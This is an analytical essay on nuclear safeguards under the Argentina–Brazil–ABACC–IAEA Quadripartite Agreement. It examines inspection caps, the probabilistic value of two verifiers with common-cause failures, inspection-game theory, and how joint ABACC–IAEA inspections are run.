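The Board's strongest power is in Article 15, and the standard of proof there favours the IAEA. The Board can act if the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", even without finding that anybody diverted uranium. A government could bring this about by blocking access. After giving the country a reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance, the Board may report it to the UN Security Council, among others. Article 22 excludes these findings from arbitration, so neither the two governments nor ABACC can delay one by taking it to a tribunal.

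Under Article 10, safeguards end on uranium that a plant has used up or diluted beyond recovery only when both ABACC and the IAEA determine that this has happened. Either inspectorate can therefore keep the material under safeguards, so a plant that wanted to write off a tank of uranium as useless waste would have to convince both. This is the treaty's clearest example of how many people probably imagine two inspectorates working.

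### Where ABACC takes the place of a state

Other clauses limit the IAEA, usually with some way for it to respond.

| Limit on the IAEA | What it can do in response |
|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil accept or refuse its proposed inspectors, through ABACC (Articles 8 and 83) | Propose others, and refer repeated refusals to the Board |
| If a state asks, sensitive design information stays on its premises or ABACC's (Article 7) | Examine it there, and return to examine it again |
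| ABACC inspectors and state representatives may accompany its inspectors (Article 87) | Insist that they don't delay or impede the work |
| ABACC may decide that unusual circumstances call for further limits on access (Article 74) | Make an arrangement that still lets it do its job, and report this to the Board |

The rule requiring the states' consent to inspectors is probably the easiest to abuse quietly. The states have thirty days to respond to each proposed inspector, and they can ask the IAEA to withdraw one it has appointed. The Board becomes involved only when repeated refusals would impede inspections, so a government could reject an especially persistent inspector without penalty. Article 13 sets separate rules for submarine fuel, and interpreting them has involved a good deal of diplomacy.

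Most of these limits appear in nearly the same form in the model agreement that the IAEA published in 1972 for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they are not special concessions to Argentina and Brazil. The Quadripartite Agreement is unusual in often naming ABACC where the model has "the State". ABACC, alone or with the state concerned, sends in the reports, accompanies the inspectors and decides when unusual circumstances require limits on access, all of which the model assigns to the state.

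ABACC therefore has two conflicting roles. It inspects plants in Argentina and Brazil, but in dealings with the IAEA it also partly represents the two governments. Under the arbitration clause, Argentina, Brazil and ABACC together choose two arbitrators, the IAEA chooses two, and those four elect a fifth. If the IAEA and one of the governments had a legal dispute about access to a plant, the treaty would therefore put ABACC on the government's side.

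ABACC is a separate legal person and signed the Quadripartite Agreement in its own name, so the other parties cannot amend the agreement without its consent. The IAEA and the two governments therefore cannot agree among themselves to remove ABACC from it, and ABACC can veto an amendment that would give the IAEA more power.

### How many days the IAEA may inspect

The agreement also caps the IAEA's routine inspections. The cap depends on a unit called the effective kilogram, which gives more weight to uranium that is closer to weapon grade. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment:

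effective kilograms = weight × enrichment²

One kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent counts as 0.81 effective kilograms, and one kilogram enriched to 4 percent counts as 0.0016. The first contains about 22 times as much uranium-235 as the second but counts for about 500 times as many effective kilograms. Each kilogram of natural uranium counts as 0.0001 effective kilograms.

A plant with no more than five effective kilograms can expect one routine inspection a year. The invented fuel plant, with 1,000 kg of uranium at 4 percent, has 1.6 and falls well within this group. Above five, Article 78 sets a ceiling in inspector-days. One inspector-day is one inspector with access to the plant for up to eight hours on one day, and 300 of them make an inspector-year. For a plant that handles uranium enriched to no more than 5 percent, and isn't a reactor or a sealed store, the ceiling is a third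 of an inspector-year plus 0.4 days for each effective kilogram:

ceiling = 100 + 0.4 × E

where E is the plant's stock or its annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. Take a plant with 100 tonnes of uranium at 4 percent. E is 100,000 × 0.04² = 160, so the ceiling is 100 + 0.4 × 160 = 164 inspector-days a year. Two inspectors working together would use that up in 82 days.

Plants with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 percent have a different formula, 30 × √E, and their ceiling is never lower than 450 days. The same 100 tonnes gives very different results under the two rules:

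| Plant | Effective kilograms | Ceiling, inspector-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | Not used | 50 |
| 100 tonnes of natural uranium | 10 | 104 |
| 100 tonnes at 4 percent | 160 | 164 |
| 100 tonnes at 5 percent | 250 | 200 |
| 100 tonnes at 6 percent | 360 | 569 |

Most of the inspection allowance for ordinary reactor fuel is the flat 100 days. Replacing natural uranium with 4 percent material, which is much closer to weapon grade, adds only 60 days. The allowance jumps sharply at 5 percent enrichment, so a state that keeps its declared enrichment just below that level faces a much lower ceiling on inspection effort. The negotiators had some reason to concentrate effort above 5 percent, because low-enriched uranium would still take months to turn into a weapon component. But the 100 tonnes at 4 percent contain 4,000 kg of uranium-235, or about 53 significant quantities,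 and the ceiling allows roughly three inspector-days a year for each.

Other clauses push the actual number of inspections below the ceiling. Article 76 requires the IAEA to keep its routine inspections to the minimum that effective safeguards allow. Article 79 makes ABACC's effectiveness one of the criteria for choosing the number. This criterion covers how promptly ABACC reports, how separate its safeguards are from plant operators, how much material is unaccounted for, and whether ABACC's reports match the IAEA's own findings. Under Articles 12 and 13 of the Protocol, ABACC, the state and the IAEA agree on an estimate of the inspection effort for each plant, taking ABACC's own inspections into account, and under normal conditions that estimate becomes the actual effort.

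If the three parties agreed on 90 IAEA inspector-days at the plant with 164, the IAEA would do without the other 74 partly because of ABACC's work. That is sensible if ABACC's inspections are good, and it helps make a regional inspectorate attractive to an agency with a limited budget. It also means that ABACC's inspections partly replace the IAEA's instead of adding to them. The IAEA's test of ABACC is also somewhat circular, because it relies partly on comparing ABACC's reports with independent checks, which become fewer as the IAEA's trust in ABACC grows.

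Under the treaty, the reduced estimate holds only while ABACC keeps sending its reports, coordinates its visits and carries out its share of the inspections, and while the information about the plant and the Common System remains valid. If ABACC stopped inspecting a plant, the IAEA would no longer have to accept the agreed 90 days. Special inspections come on top of this estimate, because Article 71 defines them partly as effort beyond the routine amount.

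### Separate conclusions from joint work

The first article of the Protocol contains both principles that NTI lists. Each inspectorate must reach "its own independent conclusions", and the two must work jointly wherever feasible, under compatible criteria.

Later articles of the Protocol spell out how to carry out the second instruction. ABACC and the IAEA plan the schedule of inspections together, including when both will be present. ABACC's technical procedures have to be compatible with the IAEA's, including how inspectors choose random samples. ABACC tells the IAEA in advance which inspection methods it proposes to use, and Article 16 requires it to send the IAEA its reports on all the inspections it makes under the agreement. Article 88 of the main agreement requires the IAEA to tell ABACC its own results and conclusions.

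Article 17 goes furthest by requiring the two inspectorates, when both need samples, to take them together and from the same randomly selected items. If a store holds 200 drums of uranium powder and the draw picks drums 14, 61 and 150, both take powder only from those three. Separate samples from the same drum can still reveal a laboratory's mistake, or show that somebody tampered with one sample on its way to analysis. But if the draw misses the one drum filled with sand, neither inspectorate samples it, so the second adds much less to the chance of detection than it would by sampling different drums.

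The two instructions can be read as compatible if the inspectorates may share the visit, the selection of drums and much of the paperwork, provided that each analyses the results itself and signs its own conclusion. Similarly, a doctor giving a second opinion often works from the first doctor's scans. Patients still find the opinion useful because the second doctor may notice something the first overlooked, though not anything the scans don't show. The Protocol seems to provide this kind of independence. It protects institutional separation but makes shared methods normal and shared information almost unavoidable.

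The Protocol does not require each inspectorate to record its conclusion before seeing the other's. Article 16 sets no date for ABACC's reports, and Article 88 leaves the timing of the IAEA's inspection results to the Subsidiary Arrangements. An IAEA analyst with a borderline result might therefore already have ABACC's clean report. If that report influenced the analyst, the two agencies' conclusions would amount to little more than one judgement. A simple rule that both agencies record their findings before exchanging them would reduce this risk without extra inspections.

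### What happens when the two disagree

The Protocol assigns day-to-day problems to a Liaison Committee of representatives from ABACC, the two states and the IAEA. The Committee must meet at least once a year to review how well the coordination is working, including the agreed inspection estimates, and to consider new safeguards methods. It may appoint a sub-committee for unresolved practical issues, which refers any it can't settle back to the Committee.

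The Committee has no authority over either inspectorate's findings. If the IAEA thinks that ABACC is no longer doing its share at a plant, the Committee or its sub-committee must meet as soon as possible. If they can't solve the problem, the Committee may propose changes, such as more IAEA inspection days, but it can't impose them. The IAEA therefore has to discuss its complaint with ABACC and the two governments that own it, though Article 19 preserves the right to take urgent action in the meantime.

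No clause specifies how the two inspectorates should reconcile opposite conclusions about the same plant, and the consequences depend on which of them is concerned. If the IAEA can't verify a plant that ABACC has passed, its Board can act under Article 15 even if ABACC disagrees, though it must take account of how much assurance the existing safeguards have provided. If ABACC is concerned and the IAEA is satisfied, ABACC can inform the two governments, and must send the IAEA a special report if it believes material may be missing. ABACC can't take the matter to the Security Council itself, so its warning alone leads to international action only if the other government takes it up or the IAEA comes to share the concern.

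## When a second verifier adds assurance: the probability argument

Under the Protocol, ABACC and the IAEA share much of their work and then reach separate conclusions. Probability theory gives a way to estimate what the second conclusion is worth. Suppose that ABACC would miss a particular violation with probability m1 and the IAEA would miss it with probability m2. If their failures are independent, the probability that both miss it is

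joint miss = m1 × m2

If each misses one violation in five, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or one in 25.

Multiplying m1 by m2 works only if the failures are statistically independent, meaning that learning of ABACC's failure would not change the estimated chance that the IAEA fails too. Often the failures are not independent. If ABACC missed a diversion because the operator kept convincing false books, the IAEA has probably missed it too, since it starts from the same books. The general formula therefore multiplies m1 by the chance that the IAEA misses the violation given that ABACC has missed it. That chance can be close to 1 even for two legally separate organisations. It can also be lower than m2 if the IAEA deliberately looks where ABACC doesn't.

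### Failures with a common cause

Engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate. Safety engineers often estimate this risk with the beta-factor model, which divides each unit's failures into two groups. A share β comes from causes that disable every unit at once, and the rest comes from causes peculiar to one unit. Two verifiers that each miss a violation with probability m then both miss it with probability

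joint miss = βm + ((1 − β)m)²

The first term is the probability that a single common cause makes both verifiers miss a violation. The second is the probability that two unrelated failures coincide. With m = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the first term is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the second is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so both verifiers miss 11 percent of violations, compared with 4 percent if their failures were independent.

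| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Joint miss if each verifier misses 20% | Joint miss if each verifier misses 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 0.23% |
| 0.5 | 11.0% | 1.01% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 2.00% |

A small shared weakness raises the chance that both verifiers miss by a larger proportion when the verifiers are good. A β of 0.1 raises that chance by about a third if each verifier misses 20 percent of the time, but makes it almost six times as high if each misses only 2 percent of the time.

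A third verifier with the same β of 0.5 would only reduce the joint miss probability from 11 to 10.1 percent, because the common cause would disable all three. Keeping two verifiers and halving β to 0.25 would reduce it to about 7 percent. If ABACC and the IAEA had money for one improvement, they would probably do better to replace a shared instrument than to invite another inspectorate.

### Opening 30 drums out of 200

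Sampling is where two inspectorates can most easily seem more independent than they are. Take a store of 200 drums of uranium powder, in which the operator has replaced the contents of 10 drums with sand. An inspector opens 30 drums at random and recognises sand whenever she sees it. She misses the fraud only if all 10 bad drums are among the 170 she leaves closed:

170/200 × 169/199 × 168/198 × … × 161/191 = 0.19

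She therefore has an 81 percent chance of detecting it. If a second inspectorate draws its own 30 drums, the probability that both miss is 0.19 × 0.19, or about 4 percent, and the chance of detection rises to 96 percent. If the second inspectorate opens the same 30 drums, the chance stays at 81 percent, because the first inspector would already have found any sand in them.

A single inspectorate that opened 60 drums would do slightly better than the two together, at 97 percent, because two separate draws of 30 overlap by four or five drums on average. So as far as sampling goes, a second inspectorate adds nothing that the first couldn't provide by opening more drums.

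These figures assume that every inspector is competent and honest. The next table relaxes that assumption in two ways. In the middle column, each inspectorate recognises a bad drum only half the time, perhaps because its laboratory makes mistakes, and each mistake is independent of the others. In the last column, recognition is perfect, but each inspectorate has a 10 percent chance of being worthless from the start, for example because its inspectors have been bribed or a superior suppresses their findings.

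| Who opens what | Every bad drum recognised | Half recognised | 10% chance that an inspectorate is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspectorate, 30 drums | 81% | 55% | 73% |
| Two inspectorates, the same 30 drums | 81% | 70% | 80% |
| Two inspectorates, separate draws of 30 | 96% | 79% | 93% |
| One inspectorate, 60 drums | 97% | 81% | 88% |

Even when both inspectorates open the same drums, the second helps if the first makes mistakes. The probability of detection rises from 55 to 70 percent because a second laboratory can find sand in a sample that the first wrongly reported as uranium. But one inspectorate opening 60 drums still has the highest probability in the middle column, since random mistakes matter less with more samples.

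In the last column, two inspectorates with separate draws have a higher chance of detection than the single large one. More sampling can't make up for corruption, because even if the single inspectorate opened all 200 drums, its chance of detection could never exceed 90 percent. The main reason to have a second verifier is therefore to protect against a dishonest or badly mistaken first one. The extra sampling is a smaller benefit, which a single verifier could provide more cheaply.

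Two inspectorates are better than one only if the chance that an inspectorate is worthless is high enough, and that threshold depends heavily on how they sample. If they draw their samples separately, two inspectorates opening 30 drums each beat one opening 60 once that chance exceeds about 1.5 percent. If they share the same 30 drums, as the Protocol requires when both need samples, the chance must exceed about 20 percent. Separate draws would inconvenience the operator, who would have to open about 55 drums instead of 30.

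### Whether separate teams make separate mistakes

The drum calculations assume that two honest inspectorates make unrelated mistakes. The best-known test of such an assumption comes from software, where engineers sometimes have several teams separately write the same program from one specification. The computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Some systems use only two versions and treat any disagreement as a warning, as a pair of inspectorates might. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

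Engineers call the method N-version programming, and it dates from 1978. It was expensive, so they used it mostly for safety-critical systems, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published an experiment testing whether independently written programs also fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California, each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared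 their answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such cases, a tenth as many. Eight programs failed together on two occasions. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

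About half of the faults involved more than one program. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them. They do if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot about 180. As a result, one of these programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

Knight and Leveson suggest that different people make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder. They also suggest that testing removes individual slips but leaves the misconceptions that many people share. Contact between classmates is a poor explanation for the common faults, because all those in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities.

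The second program was still valuable. According to the published counts, an average program failed 702 times in the million cases, while an average pair failed together 13 times. If the failures had been independent, the pair would have failed together about 0.4 times. In the beta-factor model, these figures correspond to a β of about 0.02, so when individual failures are rare, even a small fraction of shared failures makes the joint failure rate much higher than the product of the individual rates.

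Knight and Leveson point out that they tested only one small application and that their result may not extend to others. Most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other programs. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of describing it inaccurately.

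The experiment can't provide a value of β for ABACC and the IAEA, but it makes it harder to assume that β is zero just because the two employ different people in different cities. A well-made false record, like the forgotten angle, is hard for everyone to spot.

Measuring β directly would be very difficult. Knight and Leveson had a million cases and a trusted answer for each, while a safeguards inspectorate has few known violations to learn from and no trusted answers to check against. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that even in software, experiments can't justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare.

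### How a cheater responds to two inspectors

The missile programs ran on random test cases, but a government that wants to hide uranium chooses where to hide it, which makes a shared blind spot much more dangerous. Suppose ABACC and the IAEA are both blind to the same tenth of a plant, and each catches 90 percent of violations everywhere else. If violations happened at random places, together they would miss about 11 percent. A cheater who knew about the blind spot would work there every time, and both agencies would miss every violation. If each were blind to a different tenth, the IAEA would still have a 90 percent chance of catching a cheater in ABACC's blind spot.

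Mathematicians study such situations as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks someone who may gain by breaking the rules and plans accordingly. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) distinguish these games from quality control, which has no strategic adversary.

#### When cheating stops paying

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works out when a state would obey a treaty out of self-interest. Let b be what it loses if inspectors catch it cheating and d what it gains if they don't. If they miss violations with probability m, the average gain from cheating is dm − b(1 − m). That is negative, so that cheating doesn't pay, when

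m < 1 / (1 + d/b)

If a government would gain ten times as much from a secret bomb as it would lose from exposure, inspectors must miss fewer than one violation in eleven, or 9 percent, to deter it. One inspectorate with a 20 percent miss rate would not deter it. Two such inspectorates would together miss 4 percent of violations if they were independent, which is low enough, but 11 percent with a β of 0.5, which is too high.

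Nobody can measure b or d precisely, and d may be small for some governments. If neither Argentina nor Brazil badly wanted a bomb, as most of the evidence about the 1980s suggests, even mediocre inspections would have deterred them.

Inspectors should also put more effort into the places where a cheater would gain the most. Avenhaus reports that this is the best way to divide effort among different places, and that violations concentrate in those same places. This supports the treaty's emphasis on material close to weapon grade.

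#### When inspectors rely on each other

A second inspector can also lead the first to inspect less. *Inspection Games for Selfish Network Environments* (Gianini, Mayer and colleagues, 2012) models several inspectors who don't coordinate, each of whom pays for its own inspections but shares the damage from a missed violation. The paper is about computer networks, but any two inspectorates in that position would have the same incentive. If the penalty is twice the gain from cheating, a lone inspector inspects 50 percent of the time. Two inspectors each inspect about 29 percent of the time, so the chance that at least one of them inspects is still 50 percent.

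The cheater gains slightly from this. Gianini and colleagues write that more inspectors reduce the violation rate, but with these numbers their own formula gives a violation rate about 41 percent higher.

The model doesn't describe ABACC and the IAEA directly, because they coordinate. Their agreed inspection effort for each plant is written down, so if one inspectorate quietly cut back in the hope that the other would make up the difference, the other would have grounds to object.

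#### False alarms and timing

A second verifier can also increase the number of false alarms. If each inspectorate wrongly accuses an honest plant 5 percent of the time, independently of the other, the plant faces at least one false accusation almost 10 percent of the time. Independent judgement therefore has drawbacks as well as benefits for an honest operator, and the two governments have an understandable reason to want the inspectorates to compare findings.

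Avenhaus finds that false alarms weaken deterrence in his model. They make the inspector worse off for inspecting an honest state, so an inspector sure of the state's honesty would stop inspecting, and a state that expected no inspections would cheat. He proposes that the inspector commit to inspecting and credibly announce in advance how many false alarms it will tolerate. Tolerating more false alarms lets it use a more sensitive test. At the right level, the state no longer gains by cheating, and in equilibrium it complies.

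The timing of the two inspectorates' visits matters too. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses agreements with a "critical time", within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to work. If ABACC and the IAEA each visit a plant four times a year and always go together, at even intervals, an operator who diverts uranium just after a visit has three months before the next. If they took turns, he would have about six and a half weeks. Three months is also the IAEA's shortest estimate of the time a state would need to turn low-enriched uranium into weapon components. Joint visits thus have a drawback like that of shared drums, though surprise inspections reduce it.

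### Five ways of cheating or failing

The value of the second verifier depends on what has gone wrong. In the table, "could" means that a verifier has a realistic way of finding the violation but might still miss it.

| What goes wrong | Could ABACC catch it? | Could the IAEA catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| One state diverts declared material | Yes, through inspectors from the other state | Yes, through its own measurements |
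| Both states collude | Hardly, since they control it together | Yes, at declared plants |
| The IAEA is mistaken or politically constrained | Yes, and it can alert the other state | Not until the IAEA corrects itself |
| An operator falsifies source data | Yes, if it measures the affected item itself | Yes, in the same way, and sometimes from a foreign supplier's figures |
| The activity is at an undeclared site | Hardly, since accounting covers only what the state declares | Not in routine inspections; perhaps in a special inspection, if it knows where to look |

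Having two institutions matters most if the two governments collude or the IAEA fails, because in either case one institution can still work. The protection against collusion is limited, however. The IAEA would be the only working verifier, with only the reduced number of inspection days it had accepted because of ABACC's work. It could demand more only after noticing that something was wrong.

When one state cheats alone, both inspectorates can work, and the probability calculations apply most directly. ABACC's cross-inspection rule also helps most in this case.

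Source data are the measurements behind the accounts. In the Centre for International Law's text of the Quadripartite Agreement, they include the factors that convert the weight of a compound into the weight of the element. Suppose a plant receives powder that is 85 percent uranium and records it as 80 percent. Every 100 kg drum then contains 5 kg of uranium that doesn't appear in the books. ABACC and the IAEA could each weigh the drum on its own accurate scale, and both would find 100 kg, as recorded. To discover the fraud, one of them would have to analyse the powder.

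An undeclared site is much harder to find, even with two completely independent verifiers. If each has a 5 percent chance of finding it, the probability that both miss it is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, so the second verifier raises the chance of detection only from 5 to about 10 percent. Better odds would require another kind of evidence, such as the electricity supply around Pilcaniyeu that a Brazilian diplomat studied.

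## How joint inspections work, and what the record shows

ABACC and the IAEA normally inspect a plant on the same visit. The two teams agree on a programme, divide up the tasks and often measure the same drums with the same detector, then write separate reports. A single mistake at any of the shared steps could mislead both inspectorates.

### Planning the visit

In this example, a yearly stocktaking inspection at a hypothetical Brazilian plant that stores uranium powder in drums follows the steps Marzo described in 2004.

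Because the plant is in Brazil, ABACC's inspectors are Argentine. They start at ABACC's headquarters in Rio, where the operations unit tells them which parts of the plant they will inspect, whether it is running and which discrepancies from earlier visits remain unresolved. The accounting unit gives them working papers showing the stock at the last inspection, every change since then and the stock that should be there now. If inspectors verified 180 drums last year, and the plant has since reported receiving 70 and shipping 50, the papers list 200. The inspectors also collect seals, sampling flasks, radiation badges and measuring equipment.

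The IAEA's inspectors then meet ABACC's inspectors at ABACC's headquarters to decide who will do what, how to move the instruments, how to handle samples and how to follow up anything that doesn't match. ABACC's inspectors are responsible for coordinating the joint visit, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The meeting is also the first chance for one team's assumptions to spread to the other. For example, if ABACC's staff mention that the operator no longer uses the back of the store, both teams may inspect only the front.

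The operator knows about a stocktaking well ahead because it has to count its own stock first. For a short-notice random inspection, the inspectors choose the date at random and tell the operator shortly before they arrive. They give no advance notice of an unannounced inspection.

### At the plant

The inspectors first audit the records by comparing the operator's books with the reports that ABACC received and passed on to the IAEA. If the books show 71 drums received and the reports show 70, the cause is probably a typing error, but the inspectors have to check.

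They then count the drums, check the labels and choose some at random to weigh and measure. A portable detector can test a closed drum, because uranium-235 gives off gamma rays with a characteristic energy of about 186 kiloelectronvolts. Inspectors call this a non-destructive measurement, since it leaves the powder as it was. They also check the operator's own measuring equipment and take a little powder from a few drums for laboratory analysis. Each check is good at catching a different kind of fraud:

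| What the operator has done | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|
| Removed a whole drum | Counting |
| Removed 10 kg of powder from a 100 kg drum | Weighing |
| Filled a drum with sand to the right weight | Gamma detector |
| Recorded powder that is 85 percent uranium as 80 percent | Laboratory analysis |

Laboratory analysis is the most accurate check and the least common. In 2024 ABACC's inspectors made 1,581 non-destructive measurements but took only 49 samples of nuclear material, about one for every 32 measurements. An operator is therefore much less likely to be caught for a fraud that only a laboratory could find than for a missing drum.

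ABACC also took 56 environmental samples that year. Equipment that handles uranium sheds microscopic particles, which inspectors collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. If a laboratory found particles enriched to 60 percent at a plant declared to enrich uranium only to 4 percent, the operator would have to explain the discrepancy. This evidence doesn't depend on the operator's records, so it is one of the better ways to detect enrichment of undeclared uranium.

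Before leaving, the inspectors examine the seals from the last visit, replace them where necessary, service the cameras and review the pictures. If a camera recorded a forklift taking drums out of the store in March, the books should show a shipment or transfer that month.

Inspectors make separate visits to check that a plant's building and equipment still match the operator's design description, because an extra pipe could carry material around the measurement point. ABACC made 61 of these visits in 2024. Marzo listed only one for 2003, though some of the increase may come from a change in how ABACC counts them.

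### Two reports and two evaluations

After the visit, the teams may meet again to discuss anything that came up. Each team then writes its own inspection report, probably after its inspectors have heard what their colleagues think.

ABACC's inspectors have to report their conclusions, any unresolved discrepancies and whether they think the checks were suitable. Marzo calls this reporting a fundamental stage, partly because the inspectors soon go back to their regular jobs and other people have to follow up on what they found.

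ABACC's permanent staff then evaluate the inspection again. They calculate the material balance, including the material unaccounted for, and compare it with results from related plants and from the country as a whole. For example, if one plant reported sending 50 drums to another, the second plant should have received 50. ABACC then tells the national authority its conclusions. A discrepancy that nobody can resolve may become an "anomaly", which the staff must report to ABACC's Commission.

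The IAEA does its own evaluation in Vienna, where it can also use information from other countries. This final step is the part of the process most clearly separate from ABACC, but much of the evidence comes from equipment the two agencies share.

### What they share and what could mislead both

ABACC and the IAEA call sharing equipment "joint use". By the end of 2004 they had agreed on 19 sets of common procedures for safeguards equipment, and also agreed on purchases in advance.

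| Item | What they share | What each can check for itself | What could still mislead both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | The camera and its pictures | The digital signature on the pictures | A badly aimed camera or a stolen key |
| Seals | Some of the seals | The condition of the seal | A good copy, or a way in that avoids the seal |
| Instruments | Detectors and procedures | The calibration, or a reading on its own instrument | A reference standard with the wrong value |
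| Audit software | The program for comparing records | Its own accounts | A programming error or false source data |
| Samples | The drums or cylinders they sample | Its own laboratory result | Material that doesn't represent the rest |
| Final evaluation | Much of the evidence | Its own conclusion | An error in that evidence |

#### Cameras

ABACC owned 47 of the 80 safeguards cameras in Argentina and Brazil in 2024. An inspectorate that uses somebody else's camera needs to know that nobody has replaced the pictures. Modern cameras therefore sign each picture with a secret digital key, and an inspectorate with the matching certificate can tell whether anyone has altered the picture since.

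The surveillance cameras are vulnerable when their certificates are installed, because anyone who copied the secret key could sign false pictures. In 2021 the pandemic prevented ABACC and the IAEA from doing the installation together in person, so they agreed on a procedure that let ABACC watch over a video link with several high-resolution cameras, according to ABACC's *Relatório Anual 2021*. ABACC could then accept the surveillance cameras for joint use, although it had to trust that the video showed everything that mattered.

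A valid signature proves only that the picture came from that camera and has not been changed, so the camera could still be pointed at the wrong door.

Cameras and other safeguards equipment at four nuclear power plants, three in Argentina and one in Brazil, report their own condition to ABACC's headquarters, so the staff can repair some faults before they lose track of the nuclear material.

Automatic equipment can also replace inspectors. At Argentina's Atucha I plant, an unattended monitoring system verifies the transfer of spent fuel to dry storage, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024). At Brazil's Angra 2 plant in 2024, similar transfers required inspectors on site almost continuously from April to September, even with some automatic monitoring. The Atucha method is much cheaper. But an inspector on site may notice something the equipment's designers did not anticipate, so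 replacing people with one shared system makes both inspectorates more dependent on it.

#### Audit software

ABACC developed a program in 2004 that the IAEA adopted for joint audits. A new version has since replaced it. Both agencies were using that version routinely by 2021, and ABACC held courses on it in Rio and Buenos Aires in 2024.

Shared software avoids arguments about whose spreadsheet is right. But if it ignored transfers recorded on the last day of a month, an operator who discovered this could hide a false transfer there without either team getting a warning. Each agency can protect itself by checking the results against its own database. ABACC's system also runs consistency checks on inspection reports and measurements.

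ABACC supplies the figures in the IAEA's database, so the database is not a completely independent source. Marzo reports that the time ABACC took to forward a report to Vienna fell from about eight working days in 1994 to two in 1997. Faster forwarding gives anyone at ABACC less time to tamper with the figures, but also less time to find honest mistakes.

#### Sampling uranium gas

Enrichment plants use uranium hexafluoride, which is a gas when warm. It is corrosive and reacts with moisture, so samples are difficult to transport. The ABACC-Cristallini method, named after the Argentine radiochemist Osvaldo Cristallini, passes the gas over small pellets of alumina. The uranium stays on the pellets as a solid, which is easier to handle.

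The standards body ASTM International certified the method in 2019, according to ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries*, but ABACC did not use it in a routine inspection until 2024. ABACC (2025) reported in September that it was using the method routinely but that the IAEA had not yet approved it for joint use.

While only ABACC uses the pellet method, its results are slightly more independent of the IAEA's. If the pellets gave slightly wrong enrichment results, the two agencies might notice that their figures differed. Once both used the pellets, the same error would affect both results. Joint approval may still be sensible, since laboratories in several countries have validated the method and the samples are safer. The IAEA could keep most of the independence by occasionally taking a sample the old way.

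#### Laboratories

ABACC sends its nuclear samples to a network of laboratories that Argentina and Brazil provide. The IAEA has its own Safeguards Analytical Laboratory. According to ABACC (2024), that laboratory's director discussed the ABACC network with ABACC's staff in September 2024.

A separate laboratory protects against government pressure as well as mistakes. Under ABACC's cross-inspection rule, an Argentine inspector takes the sample in a Brazilian plant, but a laboratory in Brazil may then analyse it. A government that wanted to change a result might find it easier to put pressure on its own laboratory than on a foreign inspector.

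The laboratories also compare their work. ABACC's *Annual Technical Meeting* describes an exercise in which laboratories from several countries analysed identical samples, and experts met at the IAEA in October 2025 to discuss the results. Such a test can reveal whether a laboratory consistently measures too high or too low, but not whether it would resist pressure over a real sample.

#### Training

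Inspectors who train together can miss the same things even if they use separate equipment. In December 2025 ABACC trained six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA to inspect Brazil's enrichment plants. It organised the course with the IAEA, Brazil's nuclear regulator, the navy's technology centre and Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB), the state company that runs the enrichment plant at Resende (ABACC 2025). Part of the course took place in that plant. Instructors from ABACC, the IAEA, the navy centre and INB taught a similar course in 2021.

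Inspectors need to know how a plant works, and the people who run it know best, but they also have an interest in where inspectors look. If an instructor from the plant left out an unusual valve, all twelve inspectors could miss it. One of the inspectorates could reduce this risk by training some of its inspectors separately, using engineers who have never worked for the operator.

### The inspection figures

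Nearly all the published figures come from ABACC itself. For 2025, ABACC reports 75 facilities under safeguards, 119 inspections and 98 inspectors. In the table, "samples" means samples of nuclear material, and the inspection counts don't include design visits.

| | 2003 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 107 | 107 | 112 | 119 |
| Inspectors on the list | About 60 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
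| Samples | About 40 | 38 | 49 | 45 |
| ABACC's cameras | – | 44 | 47 | 45 |
| Significant quantities | – | 4,226 | 4,655 | 4,780 |

ABACC's pace of inspections has hardly changed in two decades. It completed its first thousand by 2000, its second in 2009 and its third in 2018. The amount of material keeps growing. Measured in significant quantities, it rose about 13 percent between 2021 and 2025. This growth isn't necessarily dangerous, because power reactors produce plutonium in their fuel as they run, and nobody can use it in a weapon without first separating it from the spent fuel.

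#### Time at the plants

ABACC's inspectors spent 543 inspector-days on inspections and design visits in 2024, 387 in Brazil and 156 in Argentina. That is equivalent to one and a half inspectors working every day of the year across 75 facilities. ABACC called in 55 of its 100 listed inspectors, so each worked about ten days at the plants on average. They may know reactors or fuel factories very well from their regular jobs, but most of them inspect only occasionally.

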